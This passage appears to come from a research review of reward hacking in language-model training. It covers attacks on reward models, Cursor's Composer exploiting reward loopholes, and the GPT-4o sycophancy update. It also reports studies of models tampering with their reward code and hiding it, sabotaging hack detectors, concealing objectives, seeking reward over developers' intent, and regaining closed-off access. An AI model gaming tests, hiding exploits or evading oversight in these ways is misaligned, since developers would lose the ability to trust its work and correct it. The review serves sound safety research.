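Here R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the other reward model, and T(x) is the average score R₁ gives to ordinary answers to prompt x. The constant C is large enough to make the second case always worse than the first, and λ sets the weight on disagreement between the two models. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. Suppose λ is 10 and R₁ gives an answer 2 points, which is above the average. If R₂ gives it −1, the attacker's reward is 12. If R₂ also gives it 2, the reward is −18.

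The attacks showed that one leading reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attacker's answer was worse than an ordinary one in 79 to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an attack, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attacker no longer succeeded. Unlike the studies of coding verifiers, theirs also trained policies against the repaired rewards. These policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary reward models. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the repair mainly delayed overoptimisation. The process took about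 three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

A serious weakness of the method is that it misses flaws the two reward models share. If both overrate flattery, for example, they don't disagree about flattering answers, and the formula steers the attacker away from them. The attacker's failure after two rounds therefore doesn't show that the reward model has no loopholes.

Beigi and colleagues, whose auditor network uses a reward model's internal activity to detect hacks, compared several repairs by training policies against each. On coding tasks, an 8-billion-parameter policy gamed the tests 56.9% of the time with the ordinary reward model. The rate fell to 36.4% with Bukharin's method, to 32.3% when they retrained the reward model on hacks found by their own attacker, and to 18.4% when they kept the original reward model and used the auditor to reduce the reward for suspected hacks.

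They attribute the auditor's advantage to the fact that it checks every answer during training, and call a retrained reward model a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But they froze the auditor before this training began, so the policy faced a fixed reward in both cases. The auditor may have done better because the reward model's internal activity contains information about hacks that its final score leaves out. In a sample of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers and hacks almost the same average score, while the auditor separated them clearly.

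Defences against one kind of attack may not work against another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) started with pairs of answers that people had already ranked, so they didn't have to judge each new answer. An attack succeeded if small edits to the rejected answer made it outscore the preferred one. They also inserted irrelevant sentences into good answers and counted any rise in the score as a failure. Training a reward model to resist swapped words gave it little protection against inserted sentences. Training on several kinds of attack together worked better, and using the resulting reward models in RLHF reduced reward hacking.

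## Cursor's Composer: reward loopholes closed in a product in use

Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, which reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. The company has published an unusual account of patching a reward while customers were using the model. It describes two hacks, both of which stopped increasing the reward once Cursor changed it. Cursor also argues that real users make hacks easier to catch. This is probably true of hacks that annoy users, but other companies' experience suggests that it isn't true of hacks whose results users like.

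### Training on users' reactions

Composer first learns from simulated coding tasks. These simulations can reproduce a programmer's computer quite closely, but the programmer's behavior is much harder to simulate. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a further stage of training in which Composer learns from real users instead.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of overoptimisation, much as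 it does in iterated RLHF.

Cursor has not published the reward. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, declined to describe it on the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, but said the live training looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a response. Daily Dose of DS, which dates Cursor's announcement to March 2026, gives two examples: whether the user kept an edit, and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.

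Live training can't replace simulation. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the results. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt at each task, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a lot of data. The model also has to be good before live training begins, because people won't use a bad one, and it would get no feedback.

The tests before release include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Cursor separately tests how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves the code alone when a user only wants an answer. Jackson and colleagues don't specify which of these tests run in every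 five-hour cycle.

Jackson and colleagues report results from an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the outcomes. Live training increased the rate at which Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. Delays before responses also fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or starting levels, so it is hard to judge how much these changes matter. If the reward is based on the same user reactions, the first two gains mainly show that training improved what it was designed to improve.

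### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by making tool calls, which are instructions such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples gave it no negative reward.

Composer learned to make broken calls even though training threw away the examples that contained them. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the mechanism, but the cause was probably Composer's failures on hard tasks. When it made a valid attempt and failed, training made similar attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 100%, the alternatives became more likely, including broken calls. Training didn't make broken calls less likely again because they never reached the training data.

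Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. This was easy to get right because nobody wants a broken tool call, so the penalty was unlikely to discourage useful behaviour.

### When to edit and when to ask

The second hack Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. This hack was harder to patch than the first. Cursor couldn't count every question as a failure because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

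A toy calculation shows how such an incentive can arise. The numbers are only illustrative, because Cursor's actual reward is secret. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user accepts it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. If p is the probability of acceptance, the average reward for an edit is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

The average reward for editing is negative whenever p, the chance of success, is below 50%, so the model does better by asking. At p = 40%, editing earns −0.2 on average and asking earns 0. Asking still earns more when the request is clear and the task is just difficult, even though the user's answer won't help.

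Now suppose that a needless question costs c. Editing is better if 2p − 1 is greater than −c, or

$$p > \frac{1-c}{2}$$

A penalty of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 50% to 40%, and one of 0.6 lowers it to 20%. At a penalty of 1, the model gains nothing by asking a needless question, however likely the user is to reject its edit.

A high penalty for needless questions would be fairly safe if Cursor could always identify them. Suppose instead that the penalty is 4 and the system wrongly classes a quarter of useful questions as needless. A useful question then incurs an average penalty of 1, and the model will guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking. The patch would have replaced excessive questioning with reckless editing. The model might also learn to attach a trivial edit to each question so that the system no longer counts it as a question.

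Another possible fix is to credit a question with the reward for the edit that follows it. Suppose the user would accept an edit 60% of the time if the model makes it immediately, and 90% of the time if the model asks a question first. The average reward is 0.2 without the question and 0.8 with it, so the question is worth asking if the inconvenience to the user counts for less than 0.6. Some penalty for asking is still necessary, or the model would ask whenever the answer might help even slightly.

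Composer's real incentive was worse than in the toy example, where the model still edits whenever it has a better than even chance of success. Jackson and colleagues say that because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but it hasn't said what it changed.

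Meta had the opposite problem with its chatbot characters. Nie and colleagues found that users rarely gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so models trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Rewards based on users' reactions can overvalue or undervalue questions, depending on which part of a conversation receives the reward.

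### New hacks in Composer 2.5

Cursor kept finding unwanted habits as it trained later versions of Composer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions that the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or using the terminal instead of its other tools. When Cursor noticed such habits through monitoring, it sometimes added rewards for better behaviour.

The hacks in Composer 2.5 were more sophisticated. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and Composer has to reimplement it. Tests for the missing feature provide the reward. In one case, Composer found a cache left by a type checker, worked out its format, and recovered a deleted function's signature (the function's name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode (compiled Java code) to reconstruct a third-party programming interface.

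Cursor attributes these hacks to the model's growing skill and to the number of artificial tasks, 25 times as many as for Composer 2. Nothing in its account suggests that a patch caused them. Composer had started to get most of its training problems right, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. Harder tasks and a more skilful model both make it less likely that honest work will outscore every hack.

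These hacks also took place in simulated tasks, where no users could complain. Cursor found them with AI agents that monitored the training. It doesn't say how it repaired the tasks, or how often the model had used such hacks before anyone noticed.

The released model still looked up answers when it could. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports Cursor's own study of coding benchmarks built from real bugs whose fixes are often available online or in the project's saved history. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop of any model in the study. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic, lost less than one point.

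The restrictions also prevent a model from reading documentation online, which may explain some of the drop. But the transcripts include clear cases of copying. In one, Composer 2.5 searched the project's history for the commit that fixed the bug and applied it directly.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to recover the answers to hard problems, even in an environment where no answer could leak. The models searched the project's history, then its underlying database, and then the rest of the file system. Gui argues that they learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. Composer 2.5's training shows how that could happen, but tests on finished models can't establish where they learned it.

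### Is every hack a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step from collecting data to calculating the reward may have flaws. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live use. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will react badly if the model doesn't do it. Each attempted hack therefore serves as a bug report that helps Cursor improve the training.

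Version 12 of Meta's chatbot supports this argument. During development, the reward model scored this version's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, compared with 50 to 65% for typical successful versions. But in a week-long test with real users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overoptimised the reward. They then aimed to keep this rate below 65%, and the next three versions did better with users.

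Composer's hacks fit the argument less well. If users' reactions had fully captured the harm of needless questions, the reward would have discouraged those questions from the start. Cursor discovered the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but such a reward would have no loopholes.

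Users also can't react to harm they haven't noticed. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is often too early to reveal a security flaw or code that will be hard to maintain. Cursor expects less frequent but clearer feedback as its models take on longer tasks, because users will then be judging finished work.

A hack may even improve users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's AI assistant to earn more heart emojis. Users attached hearts to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. The versions differed only in how heavily the reward weighted a prediction that the user would send a heart. Each version then answered at least a million real prompts.

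The version with the highest weight on this reward got 28% more hearts than one trained without it. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%. Users tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data had been twice as likely as average to receive one.

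The extra goodbyes can't account for most of the increase in hearts. Even if saying "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Han and colleagues found that the assistant had mainly become more cheerful, which many users may have enjoyed. But anyone who judged the versions by hearts alone would have chosen the one with the most obvious hack.

### The GPT-4o update

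The best-known failure of this kind came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of users, the case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. The comparison by Han and colleagues is better evidence on that point because their versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

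Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and an A/B test suggested that users liked it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The ratings had helped train the model, and similar signs of approval then helped persuade OpenAI that the training had worked.

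The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Meta's researchers also became more cautious about users' reactions. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. Nie and colleagues used predicted reactions to help select good training examples, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement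 learning.

Cursor could miss a hack in the same way. If Composer learned to write code that looked convincing but contained subtle errors, users might keep more of its edits and complain less, at least for a while, which would improve both of Cursor's published measures of user satisfaction. Cursor's own account of live training covers only two hacks, both of which it caught. The company doesn't say how long they lasted, how many users they affected, or whether anyone outside the company has looked for others.

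## What models learn when hacks are rewarded, punished or patched

Cursor's patches stopped two hacks from spreading, but a policy keeps what it learned before its reward changed. It may have learned something narrow, such as how to fake one test, or a broader habit of looking for whatever the grader fails to check. A patch that stops it from faking that test could leave the broader habit intact. Researchers have looked for such habits by letting models hack during training and then testing them on other tasks.

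### Does removing one hack remove the habit?

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early attempt to answer this, using models that are now several generations old. Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat. In the earliest task, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished.

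The researchers then gave the model a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, only about one in 730, and in seven of those 45 it hid what it had done. But a model trained just to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, which suggests its true rate was below about 3 in 100,000.

Next, they trained the cheating model to stop flattering users. This substantially reduced how often it tampered with its reward code, but did not eliminate the tampering. Both sides can find support in this result. The correction generalised to a very different behaviour, much as Armstrong hoped patches might, but it didn't return the model to its original state. The retraining covered only the mildest kind of cheating, so the model may have kept what it learned from the checklist task. We don't know whether correcting every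 stage would have removed the tampering.

The set-up was artificial, since the researchers told the model it was in training, gave it a private place to write out its plans, and built tasks that rewarded dishonesty. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about known hacks, then trained it on coding tasks with loopholes, which they chose from Anthropic's own training.

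The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, cooperating with malicious requests and giving misleading accounts of its aims. When the researchers asked it for help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, using RLHF on prompts that resembled chat conversations. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, using tools over many steps. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. Safety training on a wider range of situations was more effective, and so was preventing the hacking.

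### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. Adding one line to the instructions reduced the misconduct in other situations by 75 to 90%, although the model still hacked the coding tasks almost every time.

The usual explanation is that the instructions change what the model learns from the same rewarded act. If the model fakes a test when the developers clearly want working code, training strengthens a response that goes against their wishes. If they have said that faking the test is fine, the model is following instructions, and training is less likely to strengthen a general disregard for what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They think the method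 helps by narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what they reward, but call it a partial remedy that can still generalise badly.

Unlike a patch, inoculation prompting leaves the hack rewarded and is meant to limit the damage to the model's other behaviour. It is therefore most useful against loopholes that developers haven't managed to find or close. Loopholes still need to be closed where possible, because a model that hacks with permission still produces code that doesn't work.

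### Should developers penalise a hack or discard it?

Developers who catch a hack can give it a low reward or exclude the rollout from training. An experiment on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, compared the two approaches. The researchers trained the model on medium and hard programming problems, and a function checked each solution against a set of tests. A deliberate flaw let the model replace this function by including its own version in its solution.

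Before training, the model exploited the flaw in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the hack within the first 80 to 100 or so of 200 training steps. By the end, it hacked about 79% of the problems in a separate evaluation set, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. A model trained on the same problems without the flaw almost never hacked.

With a perfect detector, both remedies almost eliminated successful hacks. The final rate was about 0% when hacks were penalized and 0.9% when they were discarded from the training data. But attempts to replace the tests still became more common when hacks were discarded, which the researchers had expected a perfect detector to prevent.

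For example, suppose the model makes 100 attempts, and the developers either give hacks a reward of 0 or discard them.

| Attempt | Number | Reward with penalties | Reward with discarding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replaces the tests, wrong solution (a hack) | 20 | 0 | None: left out |
| Replaces the tests, correct solution | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the tests alone, wrong solution | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the tests alone, correct solution | 30 | 1 | 1 |

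If the developers discard the 20 hacks, all 10 remaining attempts that replace the tests are correct, compared with 43% of those that leave the tests alone, so training favours replacing the tests. If the developers penalise the hacks instead, only 10 of the 30 attempts that replace the tests earn a reward. This 33% success rate is lower than the 43% for the other attempts, so training discourages replacing the tests.

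Cursor had a related problem when it discarded broken tool calls and Composer began to make more of them. In both cases, when the developers removed the bad examples, they also removed the evidence that the behaviour was bad.

**Imperfect detectors.** Penalties also worked better than discarding flagged rollouts when the detector made mistakes. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, one penalty run learned the hack, and the average hacking rate across runs was 15%. A judge model was right only about half the time during training, mostly because of false alarms, but it caught about 85 to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but when the researchers instead discarded the rollouts it flagged, two of three runs learned to hack.

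Across all levels of accuracy, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and in one with penalties. One run with discarding failed after the system began to throw out more than half of the rollouts, which gave the hacks it missed more influence on a much smaller training set.

A mistaken penalty can teach the model to avoid good code, whereas a mistaken discard only wastes an example. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with discarding did about 2.3% better on the programming problems than models trained with penalties. Developers with a very unreliable detector therefore have to choose between protecting against hacks and preserving useful learning.

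The most effective practical detector used the model's internal activity. Its accuracy was only 80%, but penalties based on it kept hacking at 0%, a better result than the detector with 90% accuracy achieved. It may have picked up signs of a coming hack even in answers that didn't succeed in hacking, though the researchers did not establish this. In runs where hacking broke out, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, perhaps because the model shifted towards hacks they missed.

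Inoculation prompting was unreliable in the same set-up. In some runs the model hacked very little when later tested without the special instructions, but in others it had learned the hack almost completely. This doesn't contradict MacDiarmid and colleagues' findings, because they measured whether hacking spread to other kinds of misconduct, while the Qwen experiment measured whether the model learned the hack itself. The Qwen experiment used one small model and one loophole, with few runs in each condition, so the size of each difference is uncertain.

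### Does hacking transfer between tasks?

Auditing work by Beigi and colleagues provides some evidence of transfer. They trained an attacker policy on coding tasks, rewarding it for high scores from a reward model and for getting past the auditor, but not for flattery. When they then tested whether it stuck to correct answers after a user disagreed, its rate of sycophancy was 22.5% higher.

Direct training had a larger effect. When Beigi and colleagues trained an ordinary 8-billion-parameter policy against a chat reward model, without their defences, its sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. The attacker was also unusual because it had practised evading a detector as well as exploiting a reward. That may have taught it a broader skill than most policies would learn from a loophole in a coding task.

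Beigi and colleagues report that transfer sped up once the attacker had little left to gain from gaming the code. This could matter for patching, since a patch also leaves a policy with little to gain from its old hack. But they did not test how patching the coding reward affected sycophancy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A model may also hack in a new situation by using what it has read about graders. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these biases. The model exploited those five as well, although no training example had shown it doing so.

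They also trained it to conceal its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who later released an open replication, describe how four teams investigated the original model. Three worked out what it was doing. The team that failed could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data.

A policy like this doesn't have to find a loophole by trial and error. In the earlier condition for successful patching, H stands for the hacks a policy can find, so H grows as soon as this policy learns about another flaw. The same ability could make a patch work faster. If the policy learns that adding chocolate no longer earns extra points, it may stop immediately. But it would still be following the reward model and would be ready to exploit the next bias it learned about.

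Marks and colleagues created this disposition on purpose. Their experiment shows that a model can have it, but not that ordinary training produces it.

### Reward-seeking in successive versions of o3

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the same disposition, reward-seeking, in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to have it. This is a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the user or developer wants. It differs from having learned a particular hack, which a policy can pick up by trial and error without representing a grader. A reward-seeker will behave well as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

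Ordinary tests can't separate a reward-seeker from a model that pursues its developers' goals, because the two usually act alike. Højmark and colleagues therefore varied what a model was taught about its grader. They trained two copies of the same saved version on invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

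For a given feature f of the code, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

R is the share of answers with the feature, G is the grader, and D is the other party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. The subscript f means that the party prefers the feature, and ¬f means that it prefers the alternative. If 70% of answers have the feature when the grader prefers it and 20% do when the grader prefers the alternative, the result is +50 percentage points, so the model's answers follow the grader's preference. Most comparisons use the log-odds of these shares, so that changes still show up in features that are already very common or very rare.

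The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. A model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in preliminary experiments. They also tested the finished method on three models, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

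They then applied the method to successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The style features were harmless, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. When the documents instead described conflicts between the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of these and European law, the results changed comparatively little across versions. The trend is therefore unlikely to be due only to later versions learning the documents better.

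In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In the later version, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times higher when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, compared with about twice as high in the earlier version. The later version was also more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

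To test the effect of hacking separately, Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a copy trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 33 points in the original and 86 in the copy. This is the clearest sign in all these experiments that rewarding hacks teaches models something more general than the hacks themselves.

The o3 result comes from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The tests covered mainly coding, where training had been most intense, and reward-seeking might be weaker in conversation. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an informal replication done during an AI safety course, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiers. The two models differ in many ways besides the amount of training,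 so the disagreement may mean that reward-seeking depends on training details that nobody has yet identified.

Other evidence suggests that at least some recent models represent their graders internally. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward, so the representation apparently helped it earn reward.

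Højmark and colleagues argue that training against a reward-seeker's bad behaviour may only update its beliefs about what the grader rewards in that setting. The policy would then behave better there because it had learned about the patch, while its underlying disposition stayed the same. They also doubt that adding tasks that distinguish honest work from the old hack would help, since a policy that correctly predicts the new grader will score well on those tasks too.

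### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research ask why some traits spread during training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures each training pressure that makes a trait more or less common, and they checked it against real training runs. *Physics of RL* presents a hypothesis about one such pressure, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

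The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the simplest version of this kind of accounting. Suppose one update multiplies the probability of each response by 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward, and η is the size of the update. Let f be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of f is the trait's share of all responses. The update changes this share by

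$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}\big[f\,(1 + \eta\,(r - \bar{r}))\big] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

The covariance, Cov(f, r), is positive if responses with the trait earn more than average and negative if they earn less. For the 100 programming attempts, the covariance between replacing the tests and earning reward is −0.02 when the developers penalise hacks. Among the attempts left after discarding, it is +0.0625.

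The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated policy in which a hidden quality determined the reward and a separate trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation tracked both changes closely. The trait could not spread if none of the available responses had it.

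Wang and colleagues use the same equation to forecast the effect of changes to a reward model over short stretches of training. It is less reliable over long stretches because the covariance changes as the policy changes.

A toy calculation shows how variety could matter. Suppose training covers N kinds of task, each with its own loophole. A hack specific to one kind raises the reward there by a. A general habit of working out what the grader checks raises the reward by a smaller amount, b, on every task. If both start out equally common, the specific hack spreads at a rate proportional to a/N, because only one task in N reinforces it. The general habit spreads at a rate proportional to b, so it spreads faster when

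$$b > \frac{a}{N} \quad\text{or}\quad N > \frac{a}{b}$$

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.05, the specific hack wins with fewer than 10 kinds of task, and the general habit wins with more.

Reward-seeking probably starts out much rarer than most specific behaviours, and the calculation doesn't account for this. *Physics of RL* explores the effect with a fuller toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at first, the more diverse training has to be before it takes over, but enough diversity can make up for a very low starting rate. When the starting rate and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking takes over from those where it doesn't.

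The o3 results fit this hypothesis but do not confirm it. Reward-seeking increased over OpenAI's long run, but Højmark and colleagues did not compare it with an equally long run on fewer kinds of task.

### Does patching add to the variety?

A patch changes the grader but not the task, so a policy trained through many patches is scored by more graders than one whose reward never changes. If variety favours reward-seeking, frequent patching might too, because a habit of checking what the current verifier misses can earn reward under every version, while a trick that exploits one version stops working once developers fix the verifier. This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied the number of patches while keeping everything else the same.

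There is a good argument on the other side. Honest work is also a strategy that pays under every grader, as long as the patches don't block it. The two strategies earn different rewards mainly on tasks that still have a loophole. Let ε be the share of such tasks, g the extra reward from exploiting one, and c the average cost of working out what the grader wants, for instance because the policy sometimes guesses wrong. The advantage of reward-seeking over honest work is then

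$$\varepsilon g - c$$

With g at 0.5 and c at 0.01, the advantage of reward-seeking is +0.04 if 10% of tasks have a loophole. If patches reduce the share to 1%, the advantage is −0.005, and training begins to favour honest work. This supports the optimists, because patches could weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking without closing every loophole. But c might be negative in practice, because thinking about the grader can also help with ordinary tasks, such as when the instructions don't specify a format but the verifier requires one.

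The same figures suggest that the timing of patches matters. If developers close most of the loopholes only after the habit has spread, the pressure against it is an eighth as strong as the pressure that produced it, so by this simple calculation the habit would take eight times as long to lose as to gain. Closing the loopholes before training would avoid this problem, and restarting from the original checkpoint after each patch would mostly avoid it.

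Researchers could test this inference fairly easily by training three copies of a model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. One copy would train with all the loopholes open, another with all of them closed from the start, and a third while developers closed them one at a time. The researchers could then use Højmark's method to measure reward-seeking in each copy. If patching loopholes one at a time makes models seek reward, the third copy should show more reward-seeking than the second, even after both have trained for a while on fully repaired tasks.

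Results from earlier patches don't settle whether policies carry a habit of hacking from one round to the next. For example, a policy hacked the retrained counselling reward model in mostly new ways, but it had started afresh, so it can't have picked up the habit in previous rounds.

### What recent incidents and cheating rates can tell us

In the summer of 2026, a training run at OpenAI reinforced cheating. Agents later regained access to infrastructure that the company had closed off. Closing it off removed an opportunity but didn't change the reward, so the incident doesn't show how the agents would have responded to a patched reward. Punishing only the hacks that developers can see may teach a policy to hide them.

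Tests by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026 found that current models cheated at rates from 0.8% to 62.8%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

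The low rates show that extensive training doesn't inevitably produce a model that cheats whenever it can. It's unclear whether patching kept the rates low, because the models differ in size, training tasks and safety training, and their developers haven't published comparable records of which loopholes they closed or when.

A low rate could also mean that a model recognised the scenarios as tests. Højmark and colleagues found cases where models identified a conflict between the grader and users as a test, and sided with the users because they expected evaluators to approve. To isolate the effect of patching, a developer would have to train two versions of one model that differed only in their patches and compare how often they cheated on tasks neither had seen.
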